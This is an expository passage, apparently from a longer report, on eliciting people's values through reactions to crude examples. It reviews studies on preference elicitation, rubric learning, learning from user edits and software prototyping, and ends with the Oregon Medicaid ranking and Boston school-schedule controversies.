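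This check is valuable because few of the studies of errors and questions compare what people said at first with a considered choice made later. Among people who missed their favourite the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second attempt found it, compared with 45% of the rest. But a further analysis could not confirm that the extra preferences explained the improvement. People also chose places that cost about 7% more when they saw suggestions. The researchers take this as a sign of satisfaction, but the suggestions may have tempted people to spend more.

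### What this means for showing bad examples

These suggestions worked because they were attractive. Viappiani and colleagues assume that people save effort and mention a preference only when they expect it to get them something better. If so, the student has no reason to explain what is wrong with a damp basement an hour from the university, since she can ignore it. The study did not include deliberately bad places, so it does not show whether she would ignore them.

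Unlike the student, a resident who sees a filter remove a warning about a drunk driver has a reason to complain, because the filter will go on removing such warnings until somebody does. Bad examples are therefore more likely to work when people have to live with the result. If the volunteers only publish a list of decisions, residents can ignore it as easily as the student ignores the basement. The volunteers could give residents a reason to react by also showing an attractive alternative, such as a second filter that keeps the warning and removes the accusation against the teenager.

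A theorem in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) seems to make a stronger case against bad examples. A system shows a person several items and she picks her favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under broad conditions, the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask, so the system doesn't have to show her worse items to learn more about her.

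Suppose half of the residents want a lenient filter and half want a strict one. The volunteers show a resident one filter that removes nothing and another that removes everything. They learn from her choice whether to give her the lenient filter or the strict one. But they could have learned the same thing by showing her the lenient and strict filters, and one of her options would already have been good.

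The proof works for any set of items. For each item the person might pick, the system works out what it would recommend next, then shows those recommendations instead of the original items. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the new set's value as recommendations is at least as high as the old set's value as a question. Any set's value as a question is also at least as high as its value as recommendations, because the system can always recommend whatever the person picks. So no question of the same size can do better than the best set of recommendations. According to *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, the result is robust to errors in people's answers.

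This rules out using a crude model when the volunteers have a list of possible filters, know which attributes matter and want residents only to pick a favourite. In that case, they should show the best filters they have. But a resident who objects to "remove nothing" replies with a counterexample, which may carry far more information than a choice between two filters. She may also mention something that is not among the volunteers' attributes. The theorem also considers only the value of the next answer and assumes that the system can show the same items it might recommend. Alice could learn from comparing two bad flights because the program was asking about one trip to prepare for others.

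### Turning comments into written criteria

People already criticize the text that language models produce in their own words. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that the usual training signal, a rating or a choice between two answers, provides just one bit for each attempt. They propose two ways to train on written critiques that will not be available once the model is in use. In one, the model answers, receives a critique and answers again, and training makes its first answers more like its second ones. In the other, the model also learns to predict the critique. Both methods change how the model behaves, but neither produces a rule that anyone can read, so they would be more useful to the volunteers for improving a filter than for finding out what residents value.

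Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, start from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a document, and produce a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion says when it applies, what to point out and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes examples.
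2. A model receives a document with a passage marked, uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer said about it, and records which criteria it used.
3. Another model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the reviewer's concern.
4. A model revises the rubric in light of the mismatches, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

Across nine tasks, predictions about new documents scored 2.90 on average without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of one, and 4.93 with the final version after ten rounds of revision. Predictions made from the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric scored 3.97. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing the criteria down, and revising them added little.

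The average combines very different results for real and artificial comments. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, and the average score in those tasks rose from 2.16 to 4.60. In the two tasks with human comments, it rose only from 5.49 to 6.07. One of these two used research proposals, with only three documents in the final test, so its small gain could be noise. Smaller gains with human comments are what one would expect if real reviewers do not apply a fixed list of criteria. Language models also did the scoring, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether the scores agree with human judgement in this setting.

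The rubrics are easy to inspect. For the research proposals, the first draft had five criteria, such as missing citations and overblown language. The final version had nine, including one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The volunteers could try the same method on the notes that moderators wrote when they removed posts. But the model in these tests was always told which passage to comment on, so the scores do not show whether a rubric would help it find a problem. Old comments also reflect the standards of their time, which may have changed since through criteria drift.

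### Letting people correct the account of their values

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that lets people criticize what it has concluded about them. The system takes a set of choices and finds dimensions that might explain them, each described in ordinary language. It then shows people the preferences it has inferred and lets them make edits. The researchers tested this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people choosing between courses of action in moral dilemmas and another with 449 people choosing films. The described dimensions improved predictions of choices the system had not seen, and people's edits improved those predictions further.

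These experiments offer better evidence than the rubric study that corrections carry information, because they predicted people's choices. The person's task resembles answering an equivalence query. People can evidently answer such a query when it is a short description, although Blum and colleagues thought equivalence queries unnatural. The volunteers could similarly show a resident the sentence "you object to accusations but not to rudeness" and ask her to correct it.

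In an earlier study, *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), people wrote rules for a chatbot while talking to it. The full version of the tool showed three replies at a time. Users could praise, criticize or rewrite a reply, and a language model turned their feedback into a rule. If a user criticized a holiday planner for ignoring the traveller's interests, the rule would be to ask about those interests before offering an itinerary. The simpler version showed one reply, and users wrote the rules themselves. Fourteen professionals used both versions and wrote an average of 6.78 rules per chatbot with the full version and 4.42 with the simpler one.

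People using the simpler version wrote rules mainly when the chatbot did something clearly wrong. In preparatory sessions, others had found it hard to think of improvements because the replies were passable. This supports the idea behind a probe, that obvious mistakes prompt people to state rules. But good replies also prompted rules when people could compare them. One participant asked for family hikes and noticed that only one of the three replies said which were suitable for young children. She had not realized until then that the other two lacked anything.

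People also used their own words more often for criticism than for praise. Of the 40 rules from praise, 37 began with a reason the tool had offered, whereas people wrote the reasons themselves for 20 of the 28 rules from criticism. The numbers are small, but they suggest that volunteers who want residents' own reasons should ask what is wrong with a decision. A list of suggested reasons can help someone who is stuck, as it did one man who disliked a reply about pizzerias without knowing why, but it can also supply a reason that had nothing to do with the dislike.

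The study does not show whether the rules captured what people wanted. The researchers encouraged everyone to write at least ten rules per chatbot, and nobody checked the rules against later judgements. Some rules were too narrow, and others conflicted. One participant told the chatbot to give at least ten recommendations and later to give only one, because he had been thinking about a different stage of the conversation each time.

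### Learning from edits

People often correct a draft without explaining what was wrong with it. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show that a system can use such a correction in three ways. It can imitate the edited text, learn that the edited text is better than the draft, or try to reduce the amount of editing users do. They tested the first two, separately and combined, on emails and summaries. Language models played the users, each with a hidden list of preferences. Strong users edited drafts to fit every preference on their list, while weak users did so for only some of them.

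The researchers then measured how much editing new summaries needed, relative to the length of the draft:

| Method | Trained on strong users' edits | Trained on weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Combine both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked fairly well when users corrected everything but hardly worked when they stopped early. Comparison alone did worst on the strong users' summaries but best on emails, so neither method is reliable for every task.

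In their theory, the guarantee for imitation includes an error that more data cannot remove. This error grows with the distance between the starting model and the ideal one, so a crude model makes it larger. It also grows if users are unlikely to edit a draft all the way to the ideal. The guarantee for comparison has no such error, but it holds only if the drafts cover enough of the possibilities. A resident who improves a very bad draft of the forum's rules may stop when it becomes tolerable, so the volunteers should treat her version as better than the draft, not as what she wants.

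Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, raise the related objection that when users edit a draft, the draft influences what they write. Their method, PROSE, learns from texts that users write from scratch. It writes its own version of a text and revises a description of the user's preferences until its version is close to the user's. It then drops any part of the description that the user's other texts do not support. PROSE did 33% better than an earlier method designed for edits, but both methods learned from texts written from scratch in this test, so the figure measures the benefit of PROSE's extra steps, not the harm done by editing. Language models again stood in for the users.

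Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found that the amount of editing is a poor guide to whether a system has inferred someone's preferences correctly. On their own set of tasks, the amount of editing had almost no correlation (−0.11) with how closely the inferred preferences matched the true ones. Two texts can follow the same preferences but share few words. This weakens the results from Misra and colleagues, who measured success by the amount of editing. It is also a reason for the volunteers to read residents' corrections instead of counting them.

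### Whether a worse starting point teaches more

None of these experiments compares reactions to a good output with reactions to a deliberately worse one. Yoshida and colleagues used some flawed drafts, including low-quality ones written to test whether a rubric could guide revisions, but did not test how draft quality affected the comments. Misra and colleagues began with the same language model every time. The housing study comes closer, because replacing three of the six best matches with lower-ranked places brought out one more preference per person. But the researchers chose those places because the student might like them better.

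In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) did vary the quality of the starting text. They built nine systems that translated English into Spanish, halving the training data each time, from 14.7 million sentences down to 57,000. Nine professional translators each corrected output from every system. Output from the worst system needed about 23% more changes than output from the best, and took 5.03 seconds a word to correct, compared with 4.06.

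The corrected text was also worse. After correction, 24% of the sentences from the worst system fell below the researchers' standard, compared with 11% from the best. The relationship was not steady. The sixth-best system led to the fewest poor sentences (7%), and only its difference from the worst system was statistically significant. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a later study of 30 professionals and 13 newer translation engines, which found a much more complicated relationship between quality and productivity.

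Worse output therefore drew more corrections, but the translators did not correct everything. This result fits the concern that people stop editing before a draft is right. It does not show whether the extra corrections were informative. The translators were trying to produce good Spanish, and nobody used their changes to learn what they valued. If they fixed the same grammatical mistake 50 times, the last 49 corrections would have revealed very little about their values.

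The volunteers could run the missing experiment themselves. They would show half the residents the word-list filter's decisions and the other half the decisions of the best filter they can build, and collect the same number of critiques from each group. A month later, they would ask everyone to judge new messages and see which group's critiques had better predicted those judgments.

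## Compared with prototyping in requirements engineering

Software engineers have long argued over whether to build something rough first or to settle the plan on paper. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a program's users need, and it often starts with users who cannot say. In *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a textbook chapter, an analyst asks a buyer called Sharon what she wants from a new system for tracking chemicals. She cannot describe it, but says "I'll know it when I see it". Engineers hear this answer so often that they have an acronym for it, IKIWISI. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, counted it among the developments that had ended "the good old days", when a team could deal with requirements before designing or programming anything.

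### Building a version to throw away

A misunderstanding costs more to fix the later a team finds it. *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of the evidence by Kwan and Berry, cites an estimate that fixing an error after release costs about 200 times as much as fixing it while the team is still working out the requirements. Many teams therefore build a prototype, a partial version that users can try. A throwaway prototype is a rough version that a team builds to learn what people want and then discards. The team keeps improving an evolutionary prototype until it becomes the product.

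The advice to throw the first version away is old. *History of Iterative and Incremental Development* points out that Winston Royce, whom many people associate with strict planning in stages, recommended building a new kind of program twice. A 30-month project might spend ten months on a pilot version. Frederick Brooks was blunter in *The Mythical Man-Month*: "Plan to throw the first one away; you will anyhow."

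The word list is a throwaway prototype if the forum's volunteers discard it once residents have reacted to it, and an evolutionary prototype if they keep adding exceptions, as with ripple-down rules.

A team can also test a system that does not exist. In a Wizard of Oz study, people believe they are using a computer, but a hidden person produces its responses. IBM researchers did this in the early 1980s to study a typewriter that took dictation. A typist in another room typed what people said, and the researchers could limit the vocabulary so that the imaginary machine failed on less common words. One of the volunteers could also play the filter, without any programming. She would have to follow the word list exactly, because if she used her own judgement, she would let the warning about the drunk driver through, and residents would never see the mistake the volunteers learned from.

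### Seven teams and one program

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two approaches directly. Seven teams of graduate students had ten weeks to write the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects. Four teams specified first, handing in a list of requirements in week 3 and a design in week 6. The other three wrote neither document and demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders commented on all of this work, then tried the finished programs and scored each from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages:

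| | Prototyping | Specifying first |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Hours of work per team | 325 | 584 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness (not crashing or losing data) | 3.89 | 5.13 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code in about 45% less time. Their programs were easier to use and to learn, but did less and broke more easily. Both approaches produced code at about the same speed, roughly six lines an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time mainly by writing less. Kwan and Berry report that these teams wrote less because they would promise a suggested feature only if there was time, while a team with a specification would cheerfully call it "just another sentence in the spec".

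Seven teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and they were not evenly matched. The prototyping teams had an average of 53 months of programming experience, and the others had 36. The prototyping teams were also smaller, with seven people in three teams against 11 in four, so the time saved per person was about a third, not 45%. The judges were the course leaders, who had no software project of their own whose cost they needed to estimate.

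The experiment also provides little evidence about unstated wants, because nobody in it had Sharon's role. The program's calculations came from a published book, and the teams had to design only the way people would use it. So the results show how building early changes a product, but only hint at what it reveals. They suggest that a prototype helps more with problems people run into when they try it, such as a confusing menu, than with problems that rarely come up in a demonstration, such as a crash on strange input. The forum's filter has the same weakness. Residents trying it for a week would find plenty of wrongly removed adverts but might never see the post that gives away a frightened woman's address.

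In 1990 Mathiassen and colleagues had two more teams, five students in all, write the same program with a mixture of prototypes and specifications. Their four scores totalled 28 on average, compared with about 18 for either approach in the first experiment, and were more evenly balanced. But these students had better tools, fewer other courses and more hours on the project, and two of the three judges had supervised them. The researchers therefore rely on the balance between the scores instead of the totals.

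Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggested that both approaches work because a team writing the final program is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time. If they are right, the volunteers might learn as much by drafting rules, leaving them for a week and drafting them again.

Kwan and Berry describe a project in which a student was writing a drawing program for Berry, who made her write its user's manual before she programmed anything. She had planned two months for the requirements but needed nearly five, and wrote 11 versions of the manual. The project still finished on time because programming and testing went much faster than she had expected. The manual gave Berry something definite to object to, and the volunteers could similarly write a help page for a filter that does not exist yet. However, Berry had already used prototypes by earlier students,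 so he knew unusually well what he wanted.

Surveys of software companies also favour prototypes. Kwan and Berry summarize two by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, each covering 29 projects. In the first, a panel of 14 industry observers tended to give higher ratings to products whose makers got market feedback earlier. In the second, customers reported fewer defects in projects with early prototypes. Both surveys relied on what companies remembered afterwards, and well-run teams may simply be more likely to show their work early.

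### Simple devices left in people's homes

These prototypes are first attempts at a product. *Technology Probes* (Hutchinson, Mackay and colleagues, 2003) describes devices that the researchers never meant to turn into products. A technology probe is a simple working device that researchers leave in people's homes to learn about their needs, test the equipment in real use and prompt ideas for other technologies. It has one main function and logs its use. The researchers do not improve it during the trial, and they may leave out a function on purpose to provoke a reaction.

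One of their probes was an electronic board for handwritten notes, shared between the homes of relatives. Anyone could write on a note or move it, but not delete it. An American family used it in three households for six weeks and wrote more than 120 notes, many of them attempts to arrange things like collecting the children. The two sets of grandparents wrote only to the parents' household and never to each other, which turned out to be normal for them. One grandfather, new to computers, was so embarrassed by mistakes he could not erase that he drafted many of his notes on paper. In Sweden, two sisters' households wrote more than 200 notes and used the board to play connect-the-dots. In France, people pulled faces for a second probe, which shared snapshots between homes.

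Hutchinson and colleagues studied the logs, interviewed the families and held a workshop where the American family made imaginary devices out of paper and clay. The parents built a shared calendar into the refrigerator, and the grandparents made hooks by the door that showed who was at home. The researchers concluded that families needed help coordinating and wanted ways to play together, and began building prototypes for both. They judged the probes a success because these needs had emerged, the workshop had real incidents to discuss, and the families had begun to imagine something other than a desktop computer.

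This is a modest test. The researchers thought interviews would probably have missed some of the families' habits, but they did not compare what the interviews and the probes revealed. They also did not yet know whether designs based on the probes suited families better than other designs.

Unplanned faults also made the results harder to interpret. Many of the American notes were about technical problems, and the family thought the board too unreliable for anything important, so we can't tell how much they would have used a dependable one to organize childcare. A probe should be crude only in the respect its builders want to learn about. If the forum's filter also loses posts or slows the site down, residents will complain about that instead.

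### Prototypes meant to provoke

Provotypes come closer to deliberate error. Mogensen (1992), in *Towards a Provotyping Approach in Systems Development*, observed that people at work take their rules, tools and division of labour for granted, and could hardly get anything done otherwise. Watching them shows a designer what they do but not why, and asking them one by one doesn't bring out what they have stopped noticing. He proposed that designers show them a prototype to call up experiences of how they work now, without worrying about how to improve it.

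His examples come from a local branch of the Danish labour inspection service. A researcher was demonstrating a program for recording inspectors' weekly travel when someone interrupted to say, "we don't do it that way." The group discussed how to correct the prototype, and then why they did not do it that way. Two inspectors began to argue, and it became clear that the new records, unlike the old ones, would let somebody check where an inspector had been and when. Nothing in the earlier investigation had suggested that travel records were special.

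If the researcher had treated the interruption as an ordinary fault report, he would have changed a form and missed a concern about control. Mogensen thinks the issue came out because the prototype was concrete enough to keep it in view, asking "why" moved the discussion from the program to the work, and more than one inspector was in the room. The volunteers can copy all three. When a resident says "we don't remove posts like that", they should ask why not, with the post on the screen and a second resident present.

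Mogensen and Trigg (1992), in *Using Artifacts as Triggers for Participatory Analysis*, examined such moments line by line in recordings of a three-day workshop with 11 of the inspection service's staff. In one 20-minute session, the developer assumed that inspectors could record the distance they drove to each company. A participant objected that inspectors were not allowed to visit a single company and drive straight back, so the distance applied to the whole day rather than to any one company. She proposed a daily form, and the group soon talked as if the prototype already had one. The form then exposed a disagreement between one person who wanted a record of office work, in case the directorate ever demanded an account of it, and another who objected to the time it would take.

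The workshop also used cards describing awkward situations, which worked in much the same way without any software. On one card, a chemical factory under investigation had had another accident while the inspector was on holiday, and the question was where the case material was. Staff remembered a folder that an inspector had taken to another city, and a case that had sat on a lawyer's desk for six months. They dropped other cards that seemed irrelevant to their work. Mogensen and Trigg conclude that a designer must stay close enough to people's real practice for them to recognize it, while still building in some differences.

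The researchers chose the extracts they present as evidence from a workshop they had helped to run, and no comparison group discussed the same work without prototypes or cards. But a reader can follow how each disclosure came about, which isn't possible with the average scores in the students' experiment. Designers have since also aimed provotypes at the people who make products. *Challenging industry conceptions with provotypes* (2013) describes a project on indoor climate that used them to pass on knowledge about users to industry.

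### When polish costs nothing

Prototypes used to look rough because polish took time. A language model can now turn a sentence into a finished-looking app, so designers have to decide whether roughness was useful in itself. The traditional advice is to begin with a low-fidelity prototype, one that only loosely resembles the finished product, so that people discuss the idea rather than the colours. But *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) recommends interactive, high-fidelity prototypes for requirements that people cannot express, because they simulate real use. A prototype that behaves realistically but looks unfinished would follow both pieces of advice.

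In *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 24 designers and product managers at a software company to use two tools for 20 minutes each. One produced polished screens directly from a written request. The other had people describe the user and the task, offered them a range of ideas and then drew rough screens. Participants rated the polished screens higher for suiting their stage of work (a median of 5 out of 7 against 3) and for being useful in explaining ideas to others (6 against 4). They gave both tools a median of 5 for letting them concentrate on the main concepts.

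They seem to have used the polished tool less well. They adjusted fonts and colours, but nobody started again with a new request to try a different design. Some did ask for larger changes, such as a map view, but the tool either didn't make them or made them incorrectly, so attachment to the first design is only part of the explanation. The two tools also differed in much more than polish. The rough one was better at prompting people to compare designs and at suggesting ideas they would not have had themselves, probably because it offered alternatives before drawing anything.

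Designers in other studies describe both effects. One participant in *The GenUI Study* (2025) complained that polished output had "too much 'doneness'" and made it hard to start again. Those in *Beyond Automation* (2025) found that realistic prototypes helped them get accurate feedback from others, though the researchers warn that needless detail can draw comments away from the point. These are professionals describing their own work, and none of the three studies showed ordinary users the same idea in rough and polished forms and counted how many objected to the idea itself. Together with Kim and colleagues' work, in which people were reluctant to change finished-looking apps, the studies suggest that polish moves criticism towards details and makes some people hold back, but they do not measure the size of either effect.

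Generated prototypes may also be too ordinary to make people notice what they take for granted. In *Usable but Conventional* (2026), undergraduates rated screens made by AI and by a human designer. Both kinds scored well on practical qualities and less well on being interesting, and who had made them was not the deciding factor. The students saw only still images, though, and one researcher had made all the human designs.

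Language models can conduct the requirements interview too. The chatbot in *LLMREI* (2025) drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many mistakes as a human interviewer. Calculating that percentage requires a full list of requirements, which the volunteers lack. The researchers also still expect human interviewers to be necessary for unspoken requirements in sensitive or complex cases. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) likewise reports that chatbots left to chat freely tend to ask generic questions early on and struggle to uncover implicit requirements systematically.

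A prototype that appears during the conversation could help with this. *Self-Elicitation of Requirements with Automated GUI Prototyping* (2024) presents SERGUI, a system that lets customers describe what they want, see a prototype at once and receive suggestions for further features, without an analyst. In *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), 11 people used a prototyping tool to make screens for four written descriptions, and crowdworkers rated the screens on nine qualities, including whether they met the description. This is a sensible test of the tool, but a screen can match its description and still lack something that nobody thought to describe.

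Developers already work this way when they build software by chatting with a coding agent, a practice called vibe coding. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), trying out what the agent has built refines the requirements in minutes instead of the weeks a team once needed. But in that account the person reacting is the developer, who may not share the users' values. The product teams in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) gained speed, but they also described relying too much on the AI and being busy without making real progress. The same could happen to the volunteers if they generate a new filter every evening and never show one to a resident.

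### Functions and boundaries

A prototype differs from a crude classifier mainly in what people can see. A prototype shows its functions, so an inspector can try every screen of a travel program in an afternoon and notice that a form is missing, and the developer can then add it for everybody. A filter's only function is to sort messages, and residents care about where it draws the line. Each mistake shows them one case on the wrong side. Residents who object to the removal of the drunk-driver warning haven't said whether the filter should keep a warning of icy roads or a joke about a drunk uncle. The volunteers need mistakes in both directions and follow-up questions to find the rest of the line, whereas a designer can often act on a single complaint about a missing button.

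A model's fidelity can also mean either how finished it looks or how good its decisions are. A designer's paper sketch is visibly rough, but a crude filter behind a polished page can look like a considered policy. Residents who mistake it for one may argue with the forum's leadership or keep quiet. The volunteers should therefore make the page look as provisional as the filter is.

A model is harder to throw away than a software prototype. A team that discards a prototype keeps only what it has learned, but people's reactions to a model can become training data for the next one. Most of the messages residents complained about are ones the word list got wrong, so an unusual number contain "sale", "idiot" or "drunk". A filter trained only on these messages would learn a lot about those three words and little about anything else. The volunteers should carry over the rules and reasons they have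 collected, and ask residents to label a new random sample of messages for training.

Mogensen's warning about working through a series of prototypes applies equally to models. He feared that people would polish the details of the current version and gradually stop questioning the idea behind it. Other writers had recommended starting with several alternatives, but he noted that teams seldom did. After a dozen rounds of exceptions, the forum may have an excellent list of words, but people may have stopped asking whether a program should remove neighbours' messages at all. Before switching the filter on, the volunteers could set a date for switching it off, and ask residents that question while it is off.

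## What happened when crude formulas met the public

Public bodies and companies have sometimes run the forum's experiment by accident, with far more at stake for the people affected. They published or deployed a simple formula that they hoped was right, and the protests revealed values it had left out. These unplanned episodes are limited as evidence, because formulas that annoyed no one are easily forgotten and no comparison group saw a better formula.

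### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

In 1987 Oregon's legislature moved money in Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, from organ transplants to prenatal care. The Los Angeles Times (1991) traced what followed to the case of a boy who needed a transplant. A 1989 law promised to cover everyone below the federal poverty line, funded partly by covering fewer treatments. An 11-member Health Services Commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how far down the list it could afford to go.

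The Commission began with a formula, which the Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), written for Congress, sets out:

priority score = C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of the treatment, NB is its net benefit and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. Treatments with the lowest score come first. To find the net benefit, doctors estimated how patients would be faring after five years with and without treatment. A telephone survey of 1,001 residents supplied the value of each state of health, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. For surgery on children with chronic ear infections, the figures were:

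| State after five years | Value | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Trouble learning or thinking, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |

Multiplying each value by its chance and adding the results gives 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, a net benefit of 0.241. The surgery cost $1,500 and its benefit lasted 69 years, so each year of full health cost $90.20.

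The formula's inputs were rough. The estimate that 15% of untreated children would die looks far too high. If only 1% died and the others were in perfect health, the score would rise to about $215. Each cost was the midpoint of one of 14 broad bands. Survey respondents thought stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea were almost exactly as bad as severe burns over large areas of the body, and more than a third of the responses were inconsistent.

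The Commission released a draft ranking in May 1990. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, written when both worked for the state, recall that it ranked treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. In the best-known examples, capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, and splints for a painful jaw joint ranked just above removing an inflamed appendix.

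Invented figures show how a formula can rank a minor treatment above an emergency operation. Suppose a $50 dental repair improves a patient's health by 0.1 for five years, on a scale where 1 is full health, and a $5,000 emergency operation improves it by 0.9 for 50 years. The repair ranks higher because it costs $100 for each year of full health and the operation costs $111, even though the repair gives one patient six months of full health and the operation gives another 45 years. The arithmetic is correct, since the state could spend the same $5,000 on 100 repairs, worth 50 years in total. Anyone who still objects to the ranking must therefore care about something besides the total years of health gained.

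### The rule of rescue

David Hadorn, a physician who studied the episode, gave the usual explanation for the public outrage. According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, his 1991 paper analysed it using the "rule of rescue". The ethicist Albert Jonsen had coined the term in 1986, after noticing that officials would weigh efficiency when a treatment improved life but not when it saved life. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes Jonsen's description: "Our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed." Jonsen thought the impulse was morally important, but also "more instinctive than rational". The reaction to the draft could therefore show that people had this impulse, but not whether the state should follow it.

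Before publishing anything, the Commission had asked people what they valued. About 1,000 people attended 47 community meetings in early 1990, and the organizers drew 13 values from the discussions, including prevention, equity, quality of life and personal responsibility. The list also included length of life, with the reservation that extending life is worth less if its quality suffers, but it did not include rescuing people in immediate danger of death. Participants gave cost-effective treatments high priority, although some objected to letting cost alone decide. Oregon's closest thing to a comparison between asking people about their values and showing them a ranking is the contrast between these meetings and the later reaction to the list. People at the meetings endorsed the formula's principle in general terms. The formula's critics cared most about rescue, which emerged as a value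 only when they could see an actual ranking.

The comparison is loose, because those who protested may not have attended the meetings. Accounts also differ on who rejected the draft. *Priority setting in health care* says that a public outcry led the Commission to abandon the method. DiPrete and Coffman say that the results conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, physician or not. Both could be true, but if the commissioners' reaction was decisive, Oregon is better evidence about how 11 people responded to a draft than about how the public did.

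It is also unclear what people were rejecting. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 draft and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which no longer used the formula. The draft that discredited ranking by cost-effectiveness therefore hardly followed cost-effectiveness as economists measured it. Some of the absurd results may have come from bad data, and others from the value the formula left out.

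### How the list changed

DiPrete and Coffman concluded that the formula could measure the cost of curing a condition but not the importance of treating it. The Commission sorted its 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by importance. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery, such as removing an appendix, came first. Maternity care came second, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the Commission ranked the pairs by net benefit.

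The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved whatever still looked wrong. Staff thought the commissioners had moved about a quarter of the lines, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that 53% ended up at least 25 places from where the method had put them, and 24% at least 100 places away. A newcomer could use the category order to place a new treatment, but the hand adjustments followed no rule that could be reused. In June 1991 the legislature voted to fund the first 587 lines, so the first treatment not covered was surgery for a slipped disc, at line 588.

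Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and on 3 August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services refused it. The department found considerable evidence that the ranking was based on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. It objected mainly to the telephone survey, in which most respondents rated conditions they did not have. The Commission itself had reported that people who had lived with a condition rated it as less severe than other people did.

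Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect. The department answered that, by the state's own statistics, replacing the survey values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one would move 161. Anyone with a scoring formula can run the same check by replacing a doubtful input with a constant and seeing which decisions change.

The department also objected to the commissioners' use of "quality of life" and "ability to function" to adjust the list, though people at the community meetings had named both. A value most people sincerely hold can still be unfair to the people it is applied to, and the Commission could not have learned this by collecting more reactions from the majority. Hadorn's 1992 paper *The Problem of Discrimination in Health Care Priority Setting* points out that disabled people may differ from the general public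 in the results they can expect from treatment and in how they value those results.

The commissioners removed the survey data, though they did not think their method was biased. DiPrete and Coffman write that federal lawyers would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, so the commissioners' own judgement came to matter more. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, the commissioners adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview* dates federal approval to March 1993 and the first use of the list to February 1994, almost four years after the draft.

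In 2006 the Commission returned to using a formula, this time one that gave each category of care a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. It also scored suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of those affected, and used cost only to break ties. The dispute over disability was still going on in 2024, when a bill introduced in the Oregon Legislature sought to restrict the use of quality-of-life measures in the ranking. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, backed the bill by sending legislators the federal letter of 1992 and the Office of Technology Assessment's report.

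### School start times in Boston

Boston's public schools spread their start times across the morning so that one bus could serve several schools. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a program that chose a time for every school. The school committee had set the program's aims: fewer teenagers starting before 8 a.m., because early starts reduce their sleep; fewer young children finishing after 4 p.m.; attention to pupils with special needs; and lower transport costs. The program did very well on those aims, cutting the share of high school students starting before eight from about three-quarters to 6%.

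In December 2017, the district announced a plan that would have started many elementary schools at 7.15 a.m. and ended lessons in the early afternoon. Parents protested at once. They objected to waking small children in the dark, paying for hours of extra childcare, and changes that their employers would not accommodate. Civil rights groups argued that the burden would fall hardest on families with inflexible jobs. Most schools' times would have changed, and the plan's aims did not include limiting how much a family's day would shift. The superintendent withdrew the plan about two weeks after the announcement.

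Individual families objected when they saw a specific time, just as residents respond to a specific deleted post. But the district did not repeat the process with disruption added to the list of aims, so nobody found out whether a revised plan would have satisfied the parents. The researchers' bus routes, which had already saved the district about $5 million a year, stayed in use.

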